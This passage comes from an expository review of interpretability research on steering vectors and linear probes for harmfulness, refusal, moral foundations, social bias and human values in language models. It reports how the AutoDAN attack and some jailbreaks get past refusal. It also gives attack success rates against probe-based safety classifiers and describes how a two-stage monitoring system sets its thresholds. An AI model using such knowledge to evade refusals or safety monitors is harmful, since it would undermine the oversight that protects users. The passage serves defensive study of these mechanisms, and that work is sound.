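The researchers steered Llama by subtracting a multiple of the dominant direction from its activations at five layers and then restoring each activation to its original length. They gave the model 100 harmful requests, and a second model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the replies were safe. Steering raised the share of safe replies from 89 to 100 per cent. Unsteered Llama scored 55 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Moderate steering had no significant effect on that score, but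 steering strongly enough to reach 100 per cent safe replies caused a minor drop. Removing the dominant direction without pushing activations the opposite way raised safe replies to 91 per cent, and removing all 55 directions did no better.

Before steering, 89 of the 100 replies were already safe, so steering could improve only 11. A harder test used AutoDAN, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. Steering cut the attack's success rate from 94 to 50 per cent in Llama. In Qwen, the attack succeeded every time, with or without steering.

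### Judging a request and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two concepts by looking at different places in the prompt. Chat software adds a few special tokens after the user's last word to mark where the model's turn begins. Models refuse harmful requests much less often without these tokens, so the researchers suspected that refusal forms there. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

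Harmful requests that a model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts form separate clusters at both places, but the clusters could reflect either harm or refusal. We can tell which from the model's mistakes, where it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

| The model's mistake | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
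| Refuses a harmless request | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the activation mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, and a few tokens later it mostly reflects what the model is about to do. The difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 this direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1.

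Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words. After each request they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When the request is about making a cake, an unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it as "No". When the request is about making a bomb, the unsteered model answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this to "No".

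This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than make refusal words more likely. Steering along it produces an apology in one task and "Certainly" in the other, and both replies make sense if the model is treating the request as dangerous. The refusal direction makes a negative word more likely in both tasks, even where "No" means that making a bomb is harmless.

One reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, so the experiment might undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction works at a fairly shallow level, by making refusal words more likely. They expected that the model would give a mixture of negative answers and real refusals if it weren't told to choose between two words.

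The separation also helps explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some weaken the refusal signal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector that classifies requests by the harmfulness clusters. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, it was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026), a later fine-tuning method, links the harmfulness and refusal directions to make models harder to jailbreak.

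### Linear probes as harm classifiers

Companies are interested in probes because they add little computation. A probe reuses activations the model has to compute anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

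Their own probe, built at Anthropic, is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in conversations with Claude. It computes one weighted sum over the combined activations of all layers, so it uses a single direction, but in a much larger space than one layer's activations. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get such information. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. That nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged harmless science requests more often. More attacks succeeded when the probe used fewer layers. The same happened when its training did not average scores over neighbouring tokens or give more weight to the tokens that looked most harmful.

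In Anthropic's full system, the probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, whose score is averaged with the probe's. In a month-long trial, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of real traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99 per cent of what the probe passed on. The designers chose a low threshold for the probe because a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation.

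These results are impressive but cover a narrow part of harm. Tsatsos (2026) studied a broader range in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, training ordinary linear probes on single layers of four models. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a person. Alarming words appear in both the safe and the unsafe questions, so XSTest provides much of the control that Shah's study lacked. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt it had not seen. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

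The same probes did much worse on OR-Bench, a collection of toxic prompts and of harmless ones that sound harmful. Their AUROC was 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts but also 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3 per cent of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a test with only Alpaca as its harmless set would have revealed almost none of these false positives. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

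A single direction can work better than several. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compares one harmfulness direction, computed from languages with plentiful training data, with a ten-dimensional subspace from the same languages. The single direction worked best for Qwen and Gemma, but for Llama the subspace raised the score on one multilingual test from 0.653 to 0.765.

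Many of the strongest detectors are more complex than a plain linear probe. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use linear probes to select neurons from many layers and then combine them. Their detector outperforms open classifiers with 250 times as many trainable parameters. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores, which balance missed harms against false alarms, of 83 to 99 per cent on three benchmarks and concludes that safety information is linearly separable. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on one activation of the same model needs 4,097, so we can't tell from these scores how well a single direction would do. A simple linear probe in *Undercurrent* (2026), a software tool for running probes inside live models, separated toxic comments from others with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85.

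### Harmfulness under the three tests

Harmfulness does better than refusal on the sorting test. The best evidence is Tsatsos's results on unseen types of prompt, because alarming words alone could not have produced them. However, the probes also flag many harmless questions in OR-Bench, which suggests that they partly detect alarming subjects rather than adverse effects on someone's well-being.

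Zhao and colleagues have the clearest success on the steering test, because their direction changes whether a model describes a request as harmful. The effect of Shah's direction is less clear. If it represented the same thing, subtracting it should make dangerous requests look harmless and the model more willing to help, but Llama's replies became safer. Maruyama and Pace found the expected pattern in Olmo, though it was lopsided. Without steering, the model refused about 31 per cent of a mixed set of prompts. Steering towards harm sometimes raised this to nearly 100 per cent, while steering away from harm lowered it only modestly.

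One possible explanation is that Shah's steering changed the content of the replies more than the model's assessment of the requests. Llama Guard can count a reply as safe whether it is a refusal, a harmless answer or irrelevant. Another is that the direction's sign may have been reversed. Singular value decomposition does not determine the sign of a direction, because v and −v carry the same energy. Unless the researchers fixed the sign separately, "subtracting harm" may have added it, which would be expected to produce more refusals.

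Shah's dominant direction fails the structure test, and even the 55 separate probes preserve little of the structure of harmfulness. When Shah and colleagues grouped the probes' weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader categories of harm no better than chance. The average adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random grouping, was 0.0003. With ten prompts per subtype, the small differences between the probes may be mostly noise.

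Other studies have found more structure. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. In Olmo, the directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs form a fairly tight cluster, with hate speech and discrimination further out and privacy furthest away. Some of this arrangement was already present when the model's weights were random, so it partly reflects the words that people use to ask about each kind of harm.

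## Fairness and the other moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed, people condemn cheating, betrayal, disobedience and degradation as well as harm, and not only because they think these things are harmful. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked in 14 models for a separate direction for each kind of concern. Other researchers have treated fairness as the absence of social bias and computed quite different directions for it.

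### Five foundations and a split

The theory originally had five foundations.

| Foundation | What it values | What violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Kindness and protection from suffering | Cruelty |
| Fairness | Justice and rights | Cheating and fraud |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | Betrayal |
| Authority | Respect for legitimate leaders and traditions | Defiance |
| Sanctity | Purity of body and spirit | Contamination and depravity |

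*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that moral foundations theory classes care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" ones. If this grouping is right, a fairness direction should be closer to a care direction than to an authority direction.

The questionnaire that psychologists first used to measure the foundations had a single score for fairness. Critics found this too simple to capture what people in different cultures believe about dividing goods, according to *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024). A revised 36-item questionnaire from 2023, the MFQ-2, scores equality and proportionality separately, and its designers tested it in 25 populations. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of how people across cultures judge offensive language, quotes their definitions. Equality is "equal treatment and equal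 outcome for individuals", and proportionality is people being rewarded according to their merit or contribution. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) gives systematic racial inequality as an example of a violation of equality, and associates proportionality with meritocracy and what people deserve.

In the example of Ana and Ben's garden work, equality means equal shares and proportionality means payment by the hour. Neither principle counts Ben's facing eviction as a reason to give him the larger share. Someone who would give him more for that reason might appeal to care instead, so the boundary between fairness and care is partly a choice made by the questionnaire's designers.

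### Directions from moral scenarios

Yu and colleagues started from an existing set of one-sentence vignettes, each describing something that readers might condemn. In one care vignette, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style until each foundation had about 200, including 217 for fairness, and human reviewers checked them. At every layer, the researchers took the difference in means between each foundation's vignettes and a contrast set of 216 vignettes about breaches of ordinary social convention.

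The contrast set is good in some respects, because its sentences have the same format and nearly the same length as the moral ones. But the moral vignettes depict violations, so the fairness direction comes from comparing acts such as cheating with acts that are merely odd or impolite. It isn't built by comparing fair acts with unfair ones, so it may only detect that fairness is at issue.

To test the directions on a different kind of text, Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They compared the posts for each foundation with non-moral posts in seven base models, which have not yet had chat training. The two groups differed in all 35 combinations of model and foundation, with an AUROC above 0.55 in each.

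That threshold is low, only slightly better than guessing. The median across the seven models was 0.611 for authority, the easiest foundation to separate, and 0.562 for loyalty, the hardest, with fairness in between. Even the best model, Qwen2.5 7B, averaged only 0.661 over the five foundations.

The researchers also chose the most favourable layer for each combination, using the same posts that they reported results on. Choosing the layer on half of the posts and testing it on the other half would have been more convincing. The researchers considered only layers where the foundation's posts scored higher than the non-moral ones, which is the expected order. This restriction matters for fairness because the order was reversed in the late layers of three of the four Llama models.

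### Steering answers to the questionnaire

Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction while the models answered the MFQ-2. They used seven strengths, from −20 to +20 per cent of the typical length of an activation, and calculated the model's expected rating on each item from the probabilities it assigned to the five possible answers. They fitted a straight line to the change in the foundation's score.

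In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, there was at least one layer where the foundation's score rose with steering strength along a line that accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation. The two exceptions were care and authority in one Qwen model, so fairness responded as intended in all 14 models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the fairness score rose by 0.191 points for each unit of steering strength, compared with 0.239 for care and only 0.041 for authority. Steering did little damage to general knowledge, lowering accuracy on the MMLU test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models the researchers checked.

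This is clearer evidence than the Reddit results, but it shows less about fairness than readers might infer from the number 68. The researchers scored only the foundation they were steering towards, so the fairness vector might have raised care and loyalty as well. A vector that simply made a model agree with more statements could also raise the fairness score. In a further experiment, the researchers used a questionnaire about general human values and corrected for a model's overall tendency to give high or low ratings. Adding a vector computed as care minus authority moved values such as benevolence and tradition in the predicted directions in 76 per cent of cases. This makes mere agreement a less likely explanation for the care and authority results, but the researchers did not test the fairness vector in this experiment.

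The fairness score was also the average of the equality and proportionality items. If steering had raised equality by one point and lowered proportionality by half a point, the average would still have risen.

### Features for care and fairness

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the directions down into smaller features. GPT-5.1 described each feature from the web pages that activated it most, and experts in the theory checked the descriptions. The researchers report that the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct divides into features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

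The evidence for physical suffering is good, since the feature the paper cites responds to graphic descriptions of atrocities and of animals dying in pain. But the feature it cites for emotional distress is listed under authority in the paper's table, where it is described as "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes". The feature number may be a misprint, since other features in the table concern trauma and collective grief. Until someone corrects it, the distinction between physical and emotional harm has less support than the paper suggests.

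Fairness has even fewer clear features. Of the nearly 70 features that the researchers list across four models, GPT-5.1 assigned only four to fairness. They concern the quality of scientific evidence, laws and court decisions, corporate responsibility, and the idea that selfish people will be paid back. These have little in common, as one might expect of a family-resemblance concept, but GPT-5.1 probably also applied the label too loosely in some cases. For example, a feature for grading medical studies isn't obviously about fairness.

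Steering with combinations of ten features had a larger effect than steering with the original directions in 17 of the 20 cases tested. This may be because the combinations leave out parts of the original directions that have little to do with the moral foundations.

### Several foundations or one kind of harm?

Yu and colleagues argue that their results support moral pluralism over the theory of dyadic morality, which bases all moral judgment on perceived harm. The separation in all 35 combinations does not distinguish between the two theories, because the comparison was always with non-moral posts. If a model had a single direction for harm, and people saw harm in cheating and betrayal as well as cruelty, that direction could separate all five kinds of moral post from the non-moral ones.

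Contrasting the foundations with one another creates the opposite problem. In a simplified example, activations have one coordinate for harm and one for the typical subject matter of each of the five foundations. Texts about each foundation average 4 on harm, 1 on their own subject and 0 on the others, and neutral texts average 0 on everything. With neutral texts as the contrast set, any two of the five directions have a cosine similarity of 0.94, and morality looks like a single dimension. If each foundation is instead contrasted with the average of the other four, the cosine similarity is −0.25, and the directions look distinct only because the subtraction removed the harm coordinate they shared.

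Even so, some foundations were hard to tell apart. Yu and colleagues computed a vector for each pair of foundations and measured how far apart the two groups of posts were along it. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, but loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.07 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.52. The gap between loyalty and authority was 0.27 or less in all 14 models.

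Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, which contradicts the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations. The researchers suggest that training brings fairness, loyalty and authority closer together by rewarding compliance. They present the results as support for pluralism in the main text, but warn in an appendix against reading these patterns as a direct test of the theory as an account of human morality.

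*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides better evidence on whether models represent moral content along a single direction. Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes for six moral foundations, including liberty, on OLMo models. Each moral sentence was paired with its own neutral sentence of similar topic, length and structure, which avoids the problem of Shah's ten shared prompts. The average cosine similarity between the six directions was 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the layer, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts treated in the same way.

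The foundations therefore seem to share a component but are far from identical. Sampling noise may have lowered the similarities, because each probe was trained on only 32 sentence pairs. The shared component might be emotional intensity rather than morality, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The directions did not fall into the theory's two groups, but the test could not have reached the usual level of statistical significance, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three.

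So it is fairly clear that these models do not represent all moral content along one direction. This is much weaker evidence against dyadic morality, since a defender can accept that people distinguish cheating from cruelty and still hold that both seem wrong because someone seems to suffer. A more direct test would be to remove a harm direction from a model's activations and check whether the model still classifies cheating as wrong.

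### Fairness as the absence of social bias

Engineers usually call a model fair if it does not treat people differently because of their race, gender or age. A popular test of this is the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ. In one question, the police stop a speeding car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model has to say who was driving. The text doesn't specify, so the correct answer is "Can't answer". The text does contain the answer in half of the benchmark's 58,510 questions, and the model should then give that answer even if it matches a stereotype.

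*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) computed steering vectors for nine kinds of bias in three models. The researchers gave a model pairs of prompts such as "You are very accepting" and "You are very prejudiced", each followed by the same task, and found the main direction in which the activations differed. For each bias, they tried 50 combinations of wording, tasks and steering strength and kept the one with the best accuracy on BBQ. They also averaged the nine vectors into a "steering vector ensemble".

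| BBQ accuracy | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 75.9% | 84.7% |
| Single-bias vectors, on average | 65.5% | 80.1% | 86.1% |
| Ensemble of nine vectors | 69.3% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| One vector from all the data combined | 40.5% | 69.5% | 85.8% |

The ensemble did best in all three models. Since the average of nine vectors is a single vector, this looks like evidence for a general direction of bias. The poor result from combining the data seems to be evidence against one, but the method may explain it. With a difference in means, combining nine equally large datasets gives the average of their nine vectors. Siddique and colleagues instead used the direction of greatest variation, which in a mixed dataset could reflect something other than prejudice.

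They also tested whether vectors for one kind of bias reduce another. BBQ has questions that combine race with gender and race with socioeconomic status, and none of the vectors had been tuned on these. For each test, the table below shows the average result for the two matching vectors, such as race and gender, and the average for the seven others.

| Test | No steering | Two matching vectors | Seven other vectors |
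|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, race and gender | 55.0% | 69.6% | 66.3% |
| Mistral, race and status | 55.7% | 64.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama, race and gender | 80.0% | 85.9% | 85.3% |
| Llama, race and status | 83.3% | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen, race and gender | 86.6% | 89.1% | 88.0% |
| Qwen, race and status | 89.2% | 90.3% | 88.9% |

The other vectors worked nearly as well as the matching ones in most tests, and improved accuracy in 33 of 42 cases. For Mistral on race and status, the race vector helped least of the nine. Either the vectors share a general component of prejudice, or they all improve BBQ scores in some way that has little to do with any particular bias.

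### Less biased or less willing to answer?

A model can improve on BBQ just by choosing "Can't answer" more often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show this with the benchmark's own bias score for questions where the text does not settle the answer:

bias score = share of questions answered × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

Suppose a model names someone in 80 of 100 such questions and follows the stereotype in 60 per cent of those answers. Its score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If steering makes it name someone in only 40 questions, the score halves to 0.08, even if the model still follows the stereotype in 60 per cent of the answers that name someone.

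Li and colleagues steered five models, using differences in means between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the bias score fell in all 11 categories. But on questions where the text contained the answer, a score that ignores "Can't answer" replies fell in only eight categories and rose for age and religion. In a further test on 1,500 questions where the text contained the answer, steering wrongly changed 20.8 per cent of the replies to "Can't answer".

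The effect depends on the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering hardly changed how often the model answered in most categories, yet its preference for stereotypes fell in all six categories tested. So a bias vector can reduce bias without making the model answer much less often. Siddique and colleagues measured accuracy on both kinds of question, which penalises a model for refusing to answer when it has enough information. This makes their results harder to explain by reluctance to answer alone, although they did not report accuracy for each kind separately.

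To be fair on BBQ, a model should name someone when the text gives a reason to, and decline to name anyone when it doesn't. Steering every answer towards "Can't answer" by the same amount therefore helps when the text gives no reason and hurts when it does. The fairness requirement resembles the rule to treat like cases alike, which no weighted sum of the raw features could represent.

Steering can also appear to transfer between biases because it disturbs the model. *CogBias* (2026) studied errors of judgment rather than social prejudice and found that vectors for one family of errors worked almost as well on others. But vectors at right angles to them also worked almost as well, and the learned directions did only 1.6 per cent better. In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, a random direction changed nothing, so disturbance does not explain every result.

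Reducing one bias can make another worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) applied four mitigation techniques to ten models and measured racial, religious, gender and occupational bias. Techniques aimed at one bias often increased others or made the models less coherent.

### Directions for gender and race

In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) looked for a direction that represents gender, rather than prejudice, and then removed it. They asked eight chat models to state the gender suggested by a sentence and measured the probability of a female answer minus the probability of a male one. Their direction runs from sentences that a model treats as male to those it treats as female, with more weight on sentences with a larger difference, and also takes neutral sentences into account.

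The typical size of the difference was between 0.49 and 0.65 before steering. Removing the direction reduced it to 0.02 in Mistral Nemo 12B but only to 0.37 in OLMo 2 7B. The weighting helped in most models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, an ordinary difference in means reduced the typical size only from 0.65 to 0.60, while the weighted version reduced it to 0.32.

However, a score near zero does not always indicate fairness, because only half of the dataset had its explicitly gendered words replaced with neutral ones. If a sentence says that someone is a woman, a model that gives equal probability to both answers has lost information it should use.

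The gender direction transferred partly to new tasks. In a small Qwen model, it predicted the model's pronoun choices in unfamiliar sentences fairly well (correlation 0.82). But most sentences scored as more female along the direction than the model's answers suggested. Steering did not work properly until Cyberey and colleagues recentred the activations using a third of the new examples. After a similar correction, the model's job predictions for typically male and typically female names also became more alike.

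Race vectors can transfer in a similar way. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) measured how much a model's output changed when only a person's race changed. Vectors, each learned on one of two datasets, reduced this effect in seven of eight combinations of vector and dataset. In COMPAS data, one vector increased the effect at high strengths.

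These experiments show that a direction can reduce the same bias in a new task, but not that gender and race share a direction for unfairness. Cyberey and colleagues warn that a model can look fair on gender and on race separately and still be biased against Black women, for example.

### Judging fairness by the three tests

The fairness direction sorts text less well than the harmfulness direction. Yu and colleagues' direction separates posts about fairness from non-moral posts only weakly, and in some Llama layers it ranks the non-moral posts higher. Most people would want a fairness direction to separate fair acts from unfair ones, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether theirs does.

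Steering works better when the goal is narrow. A fairness vector raised the questionnaire score in every model, and bias vectors improved answers about several kinds of social group. But some of that improvement came from models answering less often, and the religion vector had mixed effects. In a later version of their paper, Siddique and colleagues found that the religion vector raised Mistral's accuracy on BBQ from 51.2 to 58.0 per cent but lowered its score on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes, from 87.6 to 83.5 out of 100. Absence of bias also has several statistical definitions that can conflict, so a vector that improves one measure may worsen another.

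The largest gap in the evidence concerns the structure test. No published experiment seems to have tested whether steering a model towards equality also changes its support for proportionality. *Tracing Moral Foundations* averages the two, and *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a version of the older questionnaire, which does not distinguish them.

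The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could compute an equality vector from stories about unequal treatment and a proportionality vector from stories about unrewarded effort, add each to the model in turn, and report its MFQ-2 scores for equality and proportionality. They could also ask the model to divide Ana and Ben's pay. If the equality vector moved the answer towards equal shares and the proportionality vector moved it towards payment by the hour, a single fairness vector would have to favour one of these divisions or compromise between them.

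## Twenty human values and the relations between them

Comparing equality and proportionality vectors would test only one relation between two values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory predicts how each basic human value relates to all the others, and *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check 20 steering vectors together. Vectors built from a model's activations matched the theory moderately well. Vectors trained for their effect on a model's answers hardly matched it, although they steered about as well in one of the two models tested.

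### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz defines values as goals that guide people across situations and that matter more to some people than to others. The original 1992 theory lists ten, including power, tradition, hedonism and benevolence. Two values conflict if acting on one tends to hinder the other. For example, power conflicts with universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and tradition conflicts with hedonism (Schwartz, 2022).

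The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Values that express openness to change, such as stimulation, are opposite those that conserve the existing order, such as conformity. Achievement and power, which promote a person's own interests, are opposite benevolence and universalism.

Psychologists find this circle in questionnaire data. They ask many people how important each value is to them, calculate the correlations between values, and place strongly correlated values close together on a map. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) explains that the map for human data is roughly circular. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites supporting evidence from 82 countries.

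*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the circle more finely into 19 values and tests them on 6,059 people in ten countries. The results largely support the predicted order around the circle. The paper treats the values as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, so the borders between neighbouring values are partly a matter of convenience.

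Studies of a single behaviour lack this kind of standard. An experiment with a refusal vector succeeds if the vector makes the model refuse, and no theory predicts how the vector should affect the model's curiosity or respect for tradition. Twenty values form 190 pairs, and the circle predicts how similar the two vectors in each pair should be. These predictions come from research on people, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the vectors.

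### From angles to predictions

Abootorabi and colleagues used the 19 values and a twentieth, objectivity. Their benchmark has 26,428 examples, each with a question, one answer that expresses a value and one that does not. Most come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its supporting premise as the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote the other answer. For each value, they took 200 examples and set aside 20 for testing.

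To get the predictions, they numbered the values from 1 to 20 around the circle, 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values is

T = cos(18° × number of steps between them, going the shorter way round)

Dominance, a form of power, is sixth in the order, and concern for equality and justice, a form of universalism, is seventeenth. The shorter way around the circle between them is 9 steps, so the angle is 9 × 18° = 162° and the predicted similarity is cos 162° = −0.95. Dominance and achievement are neighbours, so their predicted similarity is cos 18° = 0.95. Values five steps apart have a predicted similarity of 0.

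The researchers then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. They compared these similarities with the predictions using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs are in the same order in both and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The subtraction removes anything that all 20 vectors share, which can be a lot. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for workplace values such as integrity and accountability. The vectors for different values had cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 when they were computed by contrasting responses that followed all the values relevant to a situation with responses that violated them. The similarities fell to between 0.09 and 0.45 when the vectors were computed from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they listed the target value. Without the subtraction, a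 shared component like this could hide the circle, but with it, the test can't show whether the 20 values have anything in common.

### Vectors from activations and vectors from outputs

Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven steering methods. Four start from the activations on the two kinds of answer. One takes the difference in means, another uses a sparse autoencoder, and two move activations along a curved path instead of adding a fixed vector. The other three search for a vector that makes the model more likely to prefer the value-aligned answer. The table shows how well each method matched the circle, measured by rank correlation, and how much steering raised the model's accuracy in choosing the value-aligned answer from two options.

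| Method | Match, Qwen3.5 9B base | Match, Qwen3.5 9B instruction-tuned | Match, Llama 3.1 8B base | Accuracy gain, Qwen base | Accuracy gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: sparse autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 points | 19.9 points |
| Activations: difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Activations: rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| Activations: path in small steps | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
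| Outputs: trained on answer probabilities | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Outputs: trained on preferences | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Outputs: one simulated training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

In the Qwen base model, the vector trained on answer probabilities raised accuracy almost as much as the sparse autoencoder vector, but its match with the circle could be due to chance. The Llama results support this contrast less strongly, because the three activation methods that matched the circle best also steered far better than the output methods.

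Even the best match is only moderate. The ordinary linear correlation was also 0.51, so the angles on the circle account for about a quarter of the variation in similarity. The reported p-value of less than 10⁻¹³ overstates the certainty, because it assumes the 190 pairs are independent, but they come from only 20 vectors.

Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, weakened the match for all seven methods. Within a model family, larger models matched better. With the difference in means, the match rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9B model. But more capable models don't always match better. Gemma 4 31B reached only 0.38, slightly below Qwen3.5 4B.

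Part of the match may come from the labels. The 9,324 arguments produced 25,517 examples because many arguments were labelled with two or more values, so the same answer can contribute to several vectors. If crowdworkers tended to give neighbouring values to the same argument, averaging would make those vectors similar regardless of how the model represents the values. In a check that favoured arguments with a single label, the match for the difference in means fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama, although about half of the examples still had several labels. Wording seems to matter less, because the match for the difference in means hardly changed when a language model paraphrased every question and answer.

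### Steering one value and measuring the others

If the circle also describes behaviour, steering a model towards benevolence should improve its accuracy at choosing answers that express universalism more than its accuracy at choosing answers that express power. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19. They then corrected for some vectors being stronger and some values being easier to improve.

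They grouped the results by the number of steps between the two values and scored how consistently the average effect declined with distance. A score of 1 means the average effect fell at every step. In Qwen, the activation methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the output methods between 0.08 and 0.20. In Llama, the activation methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, while the output methods had negative scores, so their effects tended to be larger on more distant values.

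The researchers describe the activation methods as raising compatible values and suppressing opposed ones, but the corrected effects are relative to an expected change in accuracy. Suppose steering towards benevolence raises accuracy by 8 points on universalism and 2 points on power, when the expected rise is 5 points for both. The corrected effects are +3 and −3, even though the model got better at choosing answers that express power. The measurements for individual pairs are also rough, because each value has only about 20 test questions and one changed answer moves its accuracy by about 5 points.

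The researchers found a similar contrast when they used moral foundations instead of Schwartz's values. They computed vectors for six foundations, with fairness split into equality and proportionality. The revised theory groups equality with care, and proportionality with loyalty, authority and purity. For the activation methods, the average cosine similarity was 0.04 to 0.10 higher within these groups than between them. For the output methods, the difference was between −0.03 and 0.03.

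This grouping may help explain why Yu and colleagues found fairness closer to authority than to care in most of their models, since the cheating in their fairness texts may have more to do with proportionality than with equality. But the measure used by Abootorabi and colleagues averages over all pairs of foundations, so we can't tell from it how similar the equality and proportionality vectors are.

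### What successful steering leaves open

The Qwen results show that a vector can pass the steering test without preserving a concept's relations to other concepts. Many different changes to a model's activations could make it choose the traditional answer to a question. Training can produce any of them, whereas a difference in means reflects how the activations on the two sets of answers differ. A vector that raises a fairness score or lowers a bias score could also fail to preserve the concept's relations to others.

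Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the trained vectors exploit shortcuts. Each vector might instead contain its value along with a lot of noise. A vector has thousands of entries but was trained on only 180 examples, so two training runs for the same value might find quite different vectors that work equally well. The noise would hide any resemblance between the vectors for neighbouring values. Training each vector several times and comparing the results would show how much of it is noise.

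Separating the vectors for different values does not guarantee good steering either. Mittal and colleagues measured how often a model's responses complied with every workplace value relevant to a situation. Qwen2.5 7B's responses did so 60.8 per cent of the time without steering, and 60.2 per cent of the time when the researchers steered it with a combination of only the less overlapping vectors for the relevant values.

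### Is the circle the right standard?

Even a model that represented human values perfectly would not score 1 against the circle, because questionnaires recover the circle only approximately and its equal spacing of 18 degrees is a simplification. A poor match may therefore be partly due to the circle itself. Comparing the model with the correlations found in human data would avoid this problem.

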